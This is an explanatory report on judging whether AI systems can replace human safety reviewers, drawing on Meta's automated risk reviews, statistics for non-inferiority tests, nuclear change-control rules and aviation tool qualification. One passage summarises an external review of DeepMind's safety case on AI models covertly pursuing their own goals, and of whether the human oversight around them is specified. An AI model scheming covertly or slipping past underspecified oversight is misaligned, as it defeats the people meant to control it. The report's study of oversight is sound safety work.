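# Evidence that an AI substitute preserves the safety function of a human reviewer

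## What a human reviewer does for safety, and how a replacement is compared

Many kinds of work take effect only after a second person has checked them. A second radiologist reads a mammogram, a programmer reads a colleague's code before it goes live, and an inspector examines railway track. Organisations are now giving some of these checks to AI systems, and anyone who relies on a check needs to know whether it still prevents as much harm. Engineers, doctors and statisticians had methods for answering such questions long before AI reviewers existed. But engineers developed most of their methods for equipment with a written specification and steady behaviour, which trained AI models mostly lack.

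Meta has made one such replacement on a large scale. For years, its reviewers checked new features for risks to privacy and minors and for the potential to spread false or violent content, and they had to approve an update before it went out to users. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, but the product team largely decides when to ask them. Meta told the reporters that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was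 also considering automating reviews of youth risk and AI safety.

Meta went ahead with the change and later cut jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks took over from manual ones, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), the company's compliance chief, describes a programme of tens of thousands of reviews a year in which AI usually makes the first pass, experts double-check, and manual work is the fallback. Protti credits it with "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rate for the old reviewers or the new system. The critics whom Allyn and Bond interviewed expect more harm, but they had no error rates either, so the dispute can't be settled on this evidence.

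A *safety function* is what a check does to prevent harm, stated so that people can recognise and count its failures. "No feature that reveals a child's location to strangers goes live" qualifies, because an auditor could go through last year's launches and count the exceptions. "Protecting privacy" is too vague to count failures this way. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) likewise says that a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

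The *comparator* is the existing arrangement against which assessors judge the substitute. It is usually a human reviewer under real working conditions, including any backlog, and that reviewer may perform poorly. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency that accused people and began to garnish their wages without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. Human review roughly halved the error rate, but few people would want to preserve a process that was still wrong so often.

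Two error rates describe a reviewer's accuracy. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous items that the reviewer lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the reviewer blocks. Lowering one usually raises the other. Crootof and colleagues note, for example, that a classifier tuned to catch more cancerous lesions will typically flag more benign ones too. A miss rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. The Michigan percentages give the share of *alarms* that were false, which differs from both rates and depends heavily on how rare the danger is. If one item in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous items and blocks only 1% of harmless ones will still be wrong in about 92% of blocks.

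*Coverage* is the share of the items and hazards seen by the human that the substitute also sees. An AI may read every page a human reads without looking for the same things, so coverage can vary greatly with how finely one counts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review at Nature-family journals, reports that a panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms.

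### What a reviewer contributes besides catching errors

Catching errors is the easiest contribution to measure, and discussions of replacement tend to cover only that. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a human in an automated decision process. Besides correcting errors, humans serve as a fallback when the system breaks down, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, take the blame, stand in as proof that somebody looked, slow things down, keep their jobs, and link the system to its users. Several of these have nothing to do with safety. They complain that policymakers rarely say which of these they want, so there is no way to tell whether the human is doing any good.

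For safety, these are the contributions that a replacement can lose:

- **Stopping work.** Meta's reviewers could hold back a launch. An AI has that power only if someone connects its verdict to the launch, and a list of requirements that the product team ticks off for itself is a weaker barrier.
- **Asking questions.** A reviewer who doesn't understand a submission can go and ask what it is for. A system that works from a questionnaire depends on what its designers thought to include and on what the team chose to write.
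- **Escalating.** Human reviewers pass strange cases to someone more senior, or to a lawyer. An AI needs a rule or a learned habit for doing so, and the cases most in need of escalation are often ones that nobody foresaw.
- **Deterring carelessness.** People prepare work differently when they expect a sharp colleague to read it. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that product teams are not privacy experts, are judged partly on speed, and had in the past let some self-assessments turn into box-checking. An AI reviewer might deter carelessness too. It might also teach authors which phrasings get through.
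- **Spreading knowledge.** Reviewers see the work of many teams and carry lessons between them, and a code review leaves at least two people who understand the code.
- **Carrying responsibility.** A named person who signs has a reason to be careful, and someone to answer to afterwards.

Making a reviewer responsible for decisions doesn't necessarily improve safety. A reviewer who has ten seconds per case and no power to refuse can prevent very little, even if they are held responsible for the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

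The loss of knowledge may also take time to show. Crootof and colleagues describe "skill fade", the decline of human abilities once automation takes over a task. Meta's plan keeps experts for the new and difficult cases, but such experts may be hard to find in ten years if nobody has spent a few years on the ordinary ones. A test run in the month of the changeover could not detect that problem, because the experts on duty would all have trained under the old system.

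### Agreement, detection and harm

Supporters of a replacement may claim that the AI agrees with the human, that it detects as much as the human, or that the whole system causes no more harm than before. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often present evidence for one as proof of another.

Agreement is the easiest to measure, since it requires only a record of past human decisions. For example, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reports that an AI and human evaluators of tenders were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, under a preset limit of 5%, and concludes from this that performance is no worse than before. Such figures are weak evidence when danger is rare. The reviewer described earlier, who catches 90% of dangerous items and blocks 1% of harmless ones, approves about 989 of every 1,000 items when one in 1,000 is dangerous. A program that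 approves everything without reading it would therefore agree with the reviewer 98.9% of the time while missing every dangerous item.

Low agreement can also mislead, by making reviewers look worse than they are. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, two human scientists reviewing the same paper overlapped on 3.4% of their points, and a human and an AI on 5.1%. Both humans and AIs were noticing different things, and 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped far more, at 20.9%, which is an early hint of common-cause failure, where two checks fail for the same reason.

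A claim that an AI detects hazards as well as a human reviewer must be tested on items whose true status is known. The test compares the two reviewers' miss rates and false-alarm rates, so the human's errors count as errors. This is much better than measuring how often the AI agrees with the human, but reviewers with equal miss rates can still miss hazards of different severity. The human might miss mostly trivial problems, for example, while the AI misses a change that takes down a payment system. A detection test should therefore report results by type and severity of hazard as well as overall.

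The claim about harm covers the whole arrangement, including how submitters behave, the volume of work and any other safeguards behind the reviewer. If the AI has the same miss rate as the human, but faster approval leads teams to submit twice as much, twice as many dangerous items get through. Harm can also fall if a mediocre AI reviewer frees people to spend their time on the riskiest submissions. Evidence for this claim comes from outcomes. For example, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) uses the rates of reversed changes and production incidents. Outcomes come closest to what people care about, but serious harms are rare and slow to surface, and many things besides the reviewer affect outcomes.

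### Non-inferiority and the size of a test

An organisation can compare a substitute with the existing reviewer by testing for *non-inferiority*, a statistical finding that the substitute is worse than the comparator by no more than a margin fixed in advance. A replacement does not require proof that the two have exactly the same miss rate, which nobody can provide. The *margin* is the largest loss of performance that the organisation would still accept. Fixing it in advance matters because, once the results are in, there is a strong temptation to call the observed loss acceptable.

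Suppose the human reviewer misses 10% of dangerous items, and an AI replacement may miss up to 2 percentage points more. Before agreeing to that margin, it helps to work out the harm it would allow. If there are a million submissions a year and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the human lets through 100 dangerous items a year, and an AI that only just meets the margin lets through 120.

In an unpaired test, the human and the AI each review a separate batch of dangerous items (the two "arms"). The usual settings include a one-sided significance level of 5%, so that an AI whose true loss is the full 2 points has only a 5% chance of passing. A power of 80% means that an AI exactly as good as the human has an 80% chance of passing. These settings correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842 on the normal curve, and the number of dangerous items per arm is approximately:

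n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,800

The verdict then depends on the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference. Suppose each arm has 2,800 items, and the human misses 280 and the AI 294. The observed loss is half a point, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.8 points, and the AI passes. If the AI misses 308 instead, the observed loss is one point and the upper limit is about 2.3 points. The AI then fails, even though the observed loss is only half the margin, because the data can't rule out a true loss of more than 2 points.

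This is quite different from finding "no significant difference", a result often cited in small studies. If a human and an AI each review 100 dangerous items, and the human misses 10 while the AI misses 15, an ordinary test finds no significant difference. But the upper confidence limit on the loss is nearly 13 percentage points, so the study is too small to rule out a serious loss of safety.

Because the margin is squared in the formula, halving it quadruples the required sample size. The table gives sample sizes for a human miss rate of 10%. The last column shows how many ordinary submissions would contain that many dangerous ones if one in 1,000 is dangerous.

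| Margin (percentage points) | Dangerous items per arm | Ordinary submissions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 450 | about 450,000 |
| 2 | about 2,800 | about 2.8 million |
| 1 | about 11,100 | about 11.1 million |

Few organisations have 2.8 million submissions for each arm, and any that did would still have to find the dangerous items that the reviewer approved, which nobody flags at the time. Testers can address both problems with a *seeded test*, in which they place known dangerous items in the reviewer's normal stream of work. If seeds make up 1% of the stream, 2,800 of them fit into 280,000 submissions. A paired comparison, in which both reviewers get the same items, usually reduces the number needed further.

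Seeding also has weaknesses. The seeds have to resemble real dangers, including both accidental mistakes by authors and dangers an attacker would hide, and 2,800 variations on a single mistake provide much less evidence than 2,800 different mistakes would. A human reviewer who sees ten times as many dangerous items as usual may become more alert, which would make the comparator look better than it is. Testers also need a way to stop seeds that pass review from taking effect.

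### Rare failures and the limits of testing

If a reviewer misses nothing in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its true miss rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A reviewer with a true miss rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of no misses, and setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written with surgeons in mind, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A reviewer that catches all of 100 seeded dangers may still miss up to about 3% of dangers in use. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 dangerous items without a miss.

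The bound is an upper limit on the miss rate and a poor estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2022), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when analysts use them in later calculations, and they prefer to use everything already known about the case. An AI with no misses in 300 trials has a bound of 1%. An analyst who enters 1% into a risk model as the AI's actual miss rate may prefer a worse, older system that has been tested longer.

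Very low failure rates take impractically long to demonstrate by watching a system run. In the classic paper on this problem, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its failure rate is constant but unknown, and the assessor starts with no other knowledge of it. They show that the probability of it surviving a further t hours is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 114 years.

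Littlewood and Strigini consider whether other evidence could close the gap. A good record for the development method helps only a little. After n successes in n projects, an assessor who began in ignorance should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 90% after eight projects out of eight. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the system, and the description may not match the world. Combining sources adds some confidence, but far less than the several orders of magnitude required. An assessor who tests for only a thousand hours can conclude that the typical time to failure is a million hours only by more or less believing it beforehand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 itself recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such levels by statistical testing.

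Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the excuse some engineers made that, because no test can demonstrate the required reliability, regulators may as well certify software on the basis of good development practice. They want people to state openly how little confidence they have, and then either hold off or accept a less demanding requirement as a political decision about risk. They also deny having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheap computing now allows enormous simulated tests, but it is then uncertain whether the simulation is faithful and whether the mechanism that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. Both doubts apply to testing an AI reviewer on a million synthetic dangers.

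In engineering terms, a reviewer's miss rate is a probability of failure on demand, where each dangerous item is a demand. If the human reviewer misses one danger in ten, a few thousand seeded items are enough for the comparison, and the billion-hour problem doesn't arise. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery: where the human activity is known to fail often, a moderately dependable machine may already reduce the risk. The limits of testing matter when the reviewer is the last barrier before a catastrophe and the requirement is an absolute number. To support a claim of one miss in a million dangerous items, the replacement would have to review three million of them without a miss.

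### Learned components and unspecified oversight

All these calculations assume that the thing under test resembles the thing in use. That assumption is harder to meet for a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. Engineers normally check a part against a full specification, but no one can write down everything that "dangerous code" or "a risk to minors" includes, which is often the reason for training a model. Engineers also expect stable behaviour, but a language model may answer differently when an author rewords a submission, and its supplier may replace it with a new version next month. They also expect results to carry over from tested inputs to untested ones, as when a beam that holds ten tonnes can be trusted to hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that conventional software already fails to meet this expectation,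 because its failures come from odd combinations of events and not from too much of some measurable load. Training adds further problems. Crootof and colleagues mention models that fit their training data too closely and do badly on new cases, and the scarcity in any training set of rare situations, which are a good part of a safety reviewer's job.

Safety-critical industries usually address such doubts in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulation adopted the practice in 1965, after the Windscale fire. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe that people automating tasks such as diagnosis or driving have so far relied on human oversight as a central safeguard. Passing the task to AI therefore calls into question the part of the safety argument that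 depended on that oversight.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The company argued in part that people working under its default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. An outside team of six spent about four person-months reviewing the document. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026), objects that the safety case never adequately specifies what the oversight consists of "in operational terms". It also questions the comparison with employees, because AI systems work faster, make correlated errors and can produce more output than people can realistically read.

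Their counterexamples do not involve stealth. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Ordinary human controls failed to stop either one. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, could not tell whether the company had used the document for any deployment decision, and regard its gaps as typical of the field. The objection still applies to anyone who proposes to replace a human check. Unless the safety case sets out who reads which outputs, how much time they have and what they can stop, nobody can estimate how often the existing oversight fails, so there is no baseline to compare the AI against.

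## Nuclear plants: the questions asked before a safety function is changed

Barrett and colleagues could not tell from DeepMind's safety case what the human oversight consisted of. Owners of American nuclear plants have had to write down the equivalent for decades. Each keeps a final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, how operators run it, and the analyses showing that the plant can withstand a list of accidents. Engineers judge later changes against that report.

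Owners of nuclear plants constantly make changes, such as replacing a worn relay with a digital one or rewriting a procedure so that an operator has less time to act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, doesn't approve every change in advance. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner answers a fixed set of questions and may make the change without NRC approval only if every answer is favourable. This is an example of *change impact analysis*, in which engineers search systematically for everything a proposed change could affect and so decide what they must show or test again.

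NRC (2018), in Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22, Supplement 1, stresses that 50.59 sets a threshold for regulatory review and does not determine whether a change is safe. The owner's engineers must satisfy themselves that the change is acceptable before they apply the rule. If the change then fails the 50.59 evaluation, the owner can still pursue it but must apply for a licence amendment, and NRC staff then examine the change themselves.

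### From screening to the eight criteria

Most proposals never reach a full evaluation. Fox writes in *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)* that there are about ten screenings and 100 applicability determinations for every evaluation. Fox runs Nuclearn, which sells AI systems to nuclear plants.

In an applicability determination, the owner checks whether 50.59 governs the proposal, since more specific regulations cover some changes. The next step, screening, depends on the definition of a "change". The rule's text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines it as any addition, removal or modification that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation demonstrating that the plant will accomplish it. The procedures the rule covers include "assumed operator actions and response times". So if the safety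 report assumes that an operator opens a valve within ten minutes, giving that task to a computer is a change, even if the valve stays the same.

A proposal that is not screened out is evaluated against eight criteria, and it needs an amendment if it meets any one of them. Four concern increases in the frequency of an accident that the report already covers, in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, and in the consequences of either. Two concern an accident of a different type and a malfunction with a different result. The last two protect the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material and the methods of analysis on which the report relies. The owner must write down the reasons for concluding that no amendment is needed, and must send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

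Engineers apply the criteria one by one rather than combining them into a score. Under the NRC guidance, they must evaluate good and bad effects separately unless the effects depend on each other. An AI reviewer with half the human's miss rate would therefore still need approval if it could cause a malfunction with a different result. A non-inferiority test on miss rates, by contrast, pools every miss into one percentage, so a substitute can pass while failing in ways the human never did.

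### "More than minimal" and "a different result"

The rule gives no number for a "more than minimal increase". The NRC guidance for digital equipment uses a qualitative standard, under which the likelihood of failure must be "sufficiently low". This means much lower than the likelihood of failures considered in the safety report, such as the breakdown of a single component, and comparable to that of shared failures left out of it, such as design flaws and calibration errors. If an owner can show this for a new pump controller, the pump is hardly more likely to fail than before, and accidents that its failure could start are hardly more likely to happen. But a change that reduces redundancy or independence between systems counts as more than minimal.

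Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each with its own old-fashioned controller, and the safety report analyses the loss of one pump. If the owner then runs both pumps from a single digital controller, one fault can stop both. Losing both pumps is a malfunction with a different result from the one analysed, even if the new controller breaks down less often than either of the old ones.

The criterion compares the effects of malfunctions, whatever their cause. A pump that stops because of a software bug has the same result as one that stops because of a burnt-out coil. The criterion covers only malfunctions about as likely as those already in the report. An owner can therefore avoid it by showing either that the report already covers the result or that the failure is sufficiently unlikely. Both are difficult to show for a learned component.

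### How the regulator reviews changes to what people do

NRC staff use a separate manual, *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764), when a proposal changes a task that the safety analysis relies on people to perform. Under the 2007 revision, staff first estimate how much the plant's risk depends on the human action, then review the action more closely when the dependence is greater.

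The estimate starts with the change in core damage frequency, which is how often analysts expect an accident that damages the reactor core. Two further measures describe how much the risk depends on the human action. Suppose that 2% of the present risk comes from bad maintenance procedures that a reviewer let through, and that the reviewer misses 10% of bad procedures. The 2% is the action's Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of the present risk that comes from its failure. If the reviewer missed every bad procedure, ten times as many would get through, so their contribution would grow from 2% to 20% of the present risk, and the total would rise to 118%. The ratio of the new total to the old one, 1.18, is the action's risk achievement worth.

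Analysts assume that failure is certain because they are unsure how reliable people are. The same calculation would suit a language model whose miss rate is unknown, because it assumes the worst case, in which the model misses every error. If the plant's risk barely changes even then, a precise miss rate matters less. The calculation leaves out some harms, such as an AI blocking an urgent repair or authors growing careless because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes.

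Actions in the high-risk group get the most detailed review. The owner has to look at past experience with similar tasks, analyse the new task step by step, justify the staffing, the training and the division of work between people and machines, test the arrangement, and plan how to monitor people's performance afterwards. For each function newly given to a person, the NRC manual requires a description of its purpose, the conditions that call for it, and the signs that it is available, operating and achieving its purpose. An organisation could describe a reviewer's job in the same way, although the signs that a reviewer is achieving the purpose would have to come from something like a seeded test.

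Staff also check that the change leaves several independent layers of protection in place. One suggested defence against human error is to have a second person verify that important actions have been done properly. An organisation that gives a reviewer's job to AI may be removing that layer.

The manual mostly addresses the opposite replacement, in which a person takes over from automatic equipment. It quotes a 1997 NRC notice that warned plant owners about such changes. Some of the manual's requirements apply to both kinds of replacement, such as the one that owners consider who will monitor an automatic function and notice when it fails. Others have no clear counterpart for a language model. For example, an NRC reviewer can ask whether an operator has enough time, clear displays and proper training, because researchers know a good deal about how these affect people.

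### Justifying digital equipment without a failure rate

Owners who replace old controls with digital ones seldom have a trustworthy failure rate. As recently as July 2026, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, wrote that operating experience remained limited and that people did not classify failures consistently. The NRC guidance therefore accepts a qualitative assessment of three factors:

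- **Design attributes** are features that prevent failures or limit their effects. They include self-tests, independent timers that detect a frozen program, and backup equipment of a different design. Features outside the new device count too, such as a mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far.
- **Quality of the design process** covers the engineers' experience, the standards they followed, and their records of how they specified, built and tested the device.
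- **Operating experience** counts if the earlier equipment had a substantially similar architecture and worked under similar conditions.

Strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. A simple device may need less of a track record if engineers have tested it thoroughly and accounted for the states they could not test. The owner has to document the basis for this judgement in enough detail for an independent third party to verify it. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, later built this approach into its *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020).

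Littlewood and Strigini would object that a good development process is weak evidence of extreme reliability, but the NRC requires the owner to show only that a digital failure is about as unlikely as the maintenance and calibration errors that the safety report already leaves out. The NRC also aimed the guidance at modest replacements, such as relays, circuit breakers and the controls of cooling units, rather than at replacements of the system that shuts down the reactor, which would probably raise additional considerations.

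### A language model in place of the approving engineer

At a hypothetical plant, an engineer must approve every temporary change to a maintenance procedure before technicians may use it. The plant has two emergency pumps, and the engineer's safety function is to ensure that no approved procedure, or combination of procedures, puts both out of service at once. The owner wants a language model to approve the changes instead. The model would get the same documents as the engineer and have the same power to block a change.

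This example assumes that 50.59 applies because the safety report describes the engineer's review as part of how the plant controls its pumps. At a real plant, more specific rules might govern the reviewer instead. The report might also never mention the review, and the replacement could then screen out before anyone considered the eight criteria. A change impact analysis protects only documented functions, which is a serious limitation for organisations whose reviewers do much of their work informally.

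| What the owner must rule out | How it could happen here | Basis for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| More than a minimal increase in the frequency of a known accident | More bad procedures get through and disturb the running plant | Data on miss rates, then judgement |
| More than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a known malfunction | More bad procedures get through and disable a pump | Data on miss rates, then judgement |
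| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of a known accident | The accident happens while a pump is out of service | Judgement, using the plant's accident analysis |
| More than a minimal increase in the consequences of a known malfunction | One pump fails while the other is out of service | Judgement, using the plant's accident analysis |
| An accident of a different type | Approved procedures combine to start an accident that nobody analysed | No reliable answer |
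| A malfunction with a different result | One repeated error disables both pumps | The safety report, if it covers the loss of both; otherwise no reliable answer |
| A breach or alteration of a barrier's design limit | Unlikely, since the limits stay the same | Plant documents |
| A departure from the report's methods of analysis | The owner replaces the report's method for estimating reviewers' errors, if it has one | Plant documents |

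The owner can collect data on likelihood with a seeded test. Suppose authors submit 20 dangerous procedures a year and the engineer misses 10% of them, or two a year. A model that misses 12%, just meeting a margin of 2 percentage points, would miss 2.4 a year. Someone then has to decide whether one extra bad procedure every two and a half years is "minimal", given the harm each could cause. But the unpaired test described earlier needs about 2,800 dangerous items per arm, or 140 years' worth at this plant, so testers would have to invent most of them or pool cases from many plants.

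A qualitative assessment doesn't fill the gap. Operating experience could come from other plants, but only if they use the same model on similar procedures, and its relevance would have to be reassessed whenever the model is updated. Evidence about the design process is poorly suited to a component without a written specification. Design attributes are the most promising factor. The owner could add a simple conventional program that compares each approved procedure with a list of equipment and refuses to release any that would put both pumps out of service. Engineers could test that program exhaustively, but it would do only the part of the reviewing engineer's job that was easiest to specify. The model would still have to catch the dangers that nobody had thought to list.

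The criterion about different results is the hardest to meet. Suppose some wording leads the model to approve a procedure that disables the first pump. The same wording in the second pump's procedure is likely to cause the same error, perhaps the same afternoon. Two engineers on different shifts are less likely to make an identical mistake, although they may share a blind spot, and an engineer who is tired one day may be alert the next. If the safety report covers only the loss of one pump, the model has introduced a malfunction with a different result, the loss of both.

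The owner may be able to tell whether the result is new without understanding the model. If the safety report already analyses the loss of both pumps, perhaps because of a maintenance error, the result is not new, however strange the model's reasons for approving the change. This works when a reviewer controls a few pieces of equipment whose failures engineers can list. It gets much harder when one model approves changes to hundreds of systems, because there are too many possible combinations of failures to analyse.

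The other way to avoid an amendment is to show that such failures are sufficiently unlikely. For an ordinary device, engineers list the ways it can fail and assess each one. They have no complete list for a language model. A seeded test estimates how often the model misses the dangers that testers thought of, but gives little information about other dangers. The owner of this plant could not honestly rule out a new result and would have to apply for an amendment.

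At an NRC workshop in September 2025, Fox gave an example of an unfamiliar error. When asked to carry out a 50.59 screening, Claude Opus 4.1, then a leading model, produced four official-looking screening questions. The industry's guidance contains two, and by Fox's account the model had mixed up separate stages of the procedure. A trained engineer might answer a screening question wrongly but would be unlikely to make up the questions. Fox was promoting a rival product, and models have improved greatly since, but fixing this error wouldn't reveal what other unfamiliar errors remain.

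Nuclearn's remedy is to divide an applicability determination into more than 20 steps and over 80 separate calls to a language model. Another AI agent challenges the analysis. Fox considered AI ready for applicability determinations and screenings, but answered "maybe" on whether it could match engineers' rigour in a full evaluation.

### What regulators said about AI in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has mostly concluded that its existing rules are adequate for AI. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* reported that Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, thought current regulations were flexible enough to adapt to many uses of AI. In November 2026, the NRC still described its framework on its website as "generally sufficient", citing an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The agency refers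 to AI there as "super intelligence", a term it adopted after an executive order in September.

Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported that the assessment found possible gaps in 71 guides, under eight headings. These include periodic testing and monitoring, initial testing programmes that may omit AI, and "implied manual actions", where a guide assumes without saying so that a person does the work. That assumption is easy to overlook when the person is replaced, because no sentence in the guide becomes false.

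The working group preferred to write new guidance, such as staff manuals or one general guide to AI. Its least favoured options included new rulemaking and relying on existing AI standards, which did not readily address the gaps. Dennis acknowledged that, without guidance, both applicants and NRC reviewers would find it difficult to tell whether an application was complete. The agency has begun working with two national laboratories on a case involving AI that monitors the condition of equipment. According to NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, the participants discussed a draft report in March 2026.

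These statements fit the result of the worked example. Under the existing rule, a proposal to use a language model would go to the NRC for approval, and in that sense the rule is adequate. The NRC's staff would then have to answer the same open question about new failures, with little guidance on what evidence to accept. The agency has been cautious about replacement in its own work. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi, a branch chief at the NRC, describes an AI tool for the agency's reviewers as "supporting, not replacing, professional judgment".

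Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned and published a more detailed study of the technical problem, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), by the safety consultancy Adelard. The study presents Adelard's views rather than ONR policy. Adelard finds that hazards are very difficult to analyse, and that testing can achieve only so much, because AI systems usually lack a specification and their decision-making is opaque. If a system keeps learning during operation, its owner would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases.

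Adelard recommends that engineers analyse the whole system around the AI, including its users and any safeguards, before the AI component. That advice suits the two-pump example, where a conventional program and an existing analysis of the plant provided better evidence than anything known about the model. Adelard also expects that human operators may have to act as intelligent supervisors who recognise when an AI is going wrong. An owner who replaces the human reviewer can't rely on that safeguard unless somebody else supervises the AI.

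### Whether a cautious rule protects a worse reviewer

The industry has long argued that strict control of changes can harm safety. An earlier version of 50.59 was so restrictive that owners withdrew some beneficial changes when they learned they would need a licence amendment. The NRC relaxed the rule in 1999, but owners remained reluctant to install digital controls, and NEI's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* attributes this largely to "outdated and unwieldy regulations".

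The argument has some force for human reviewers. An owner must answer eight questions about the model before replacing the engineer, but none to keep the engineer, however poor the engineer's record. Suppose the engineer in the example misses 10% of dangerous procedures and the model would miss 5%. Each year of delay in replacing the engineer then lets through one extra dangerous procedure. The owner may also drop the idea because of the cost of an amendment, and the extra misses would then continue indefinitely.

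Regulators reply that 50.59 only decides who reviews a change, and that a beneficial one can still win approval. They have also made the rule easier to satisfy. The 2018 guidance on digital equipment followed more than three years of work with the industry and over 50 public meetings, by NEI's count. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, goes further. It would let owners use calculated risk to show that an increase in likelihood is no more than minimal. It would also let owners with an approved programme for checking their computer models change some methods of analysis without asking first.

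Under the NRC's proposal, plant owners would also consider safety margins and layers of protection, and the risk calculations would supplement the existing safety analysis without replacing it. The public could comment until August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

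The proposal would help the owner in the example argue about likelihood if someone had measured how often the engineer and the model each miss a danger. It would not change the criteria on new types of accident and different results, so the model would still need an amendment. That requirement seems reasonable for a reviewer untried in this role, because a lower miss rate on known dangers doesn't rule out a rare failure that disables both pumps. It is harder to defend if the amendment takes years and the engineer is known to miss many dangers. Meanwhile, the owner could run the model alongside the engineer, who would keep the final say, and record what each misses.

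## Aircraft and car software: qualifying a tool that replaces a human check

Developers of aircraft software follow a more direct rule than owners of nuclear plants, who have to work out what a new reviewer might do to the plant. They have this rule because software tools have been taking over their engineers' checks for decades. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, much of the evidence that a program is safe comes from people who review its requirements, read its code and test it. If a tool takes over one of these tasks and nobody verifies its output, the developer must *qualify* the tool, which means producing evidence that it does the task dependably. A companion standard, DO-330, lists the evidence needed.

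The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts both standards as one way of meeting its rules, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The principle, according to Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* (2015), is that a qualified tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. This resembles a non-inferiority test, except that nobody has to measure how many errors the human reviewers missed. The developer shows that the tool meets its own written requirements, and the comparison with people remains a matter of judgement.

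### When a tool needs qualification

FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) turned the rule into three questions and required a tool to be qualified only if the answer to all three was yes. Could the tool insert an error into the aircraft's software, or fail to detect one? Will no other required check verify its output? Does the developer use that output to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives? In 2018 the FAA cancelled the order, which explained an earlier version of the standard, but DO-178C keeps the same rule.

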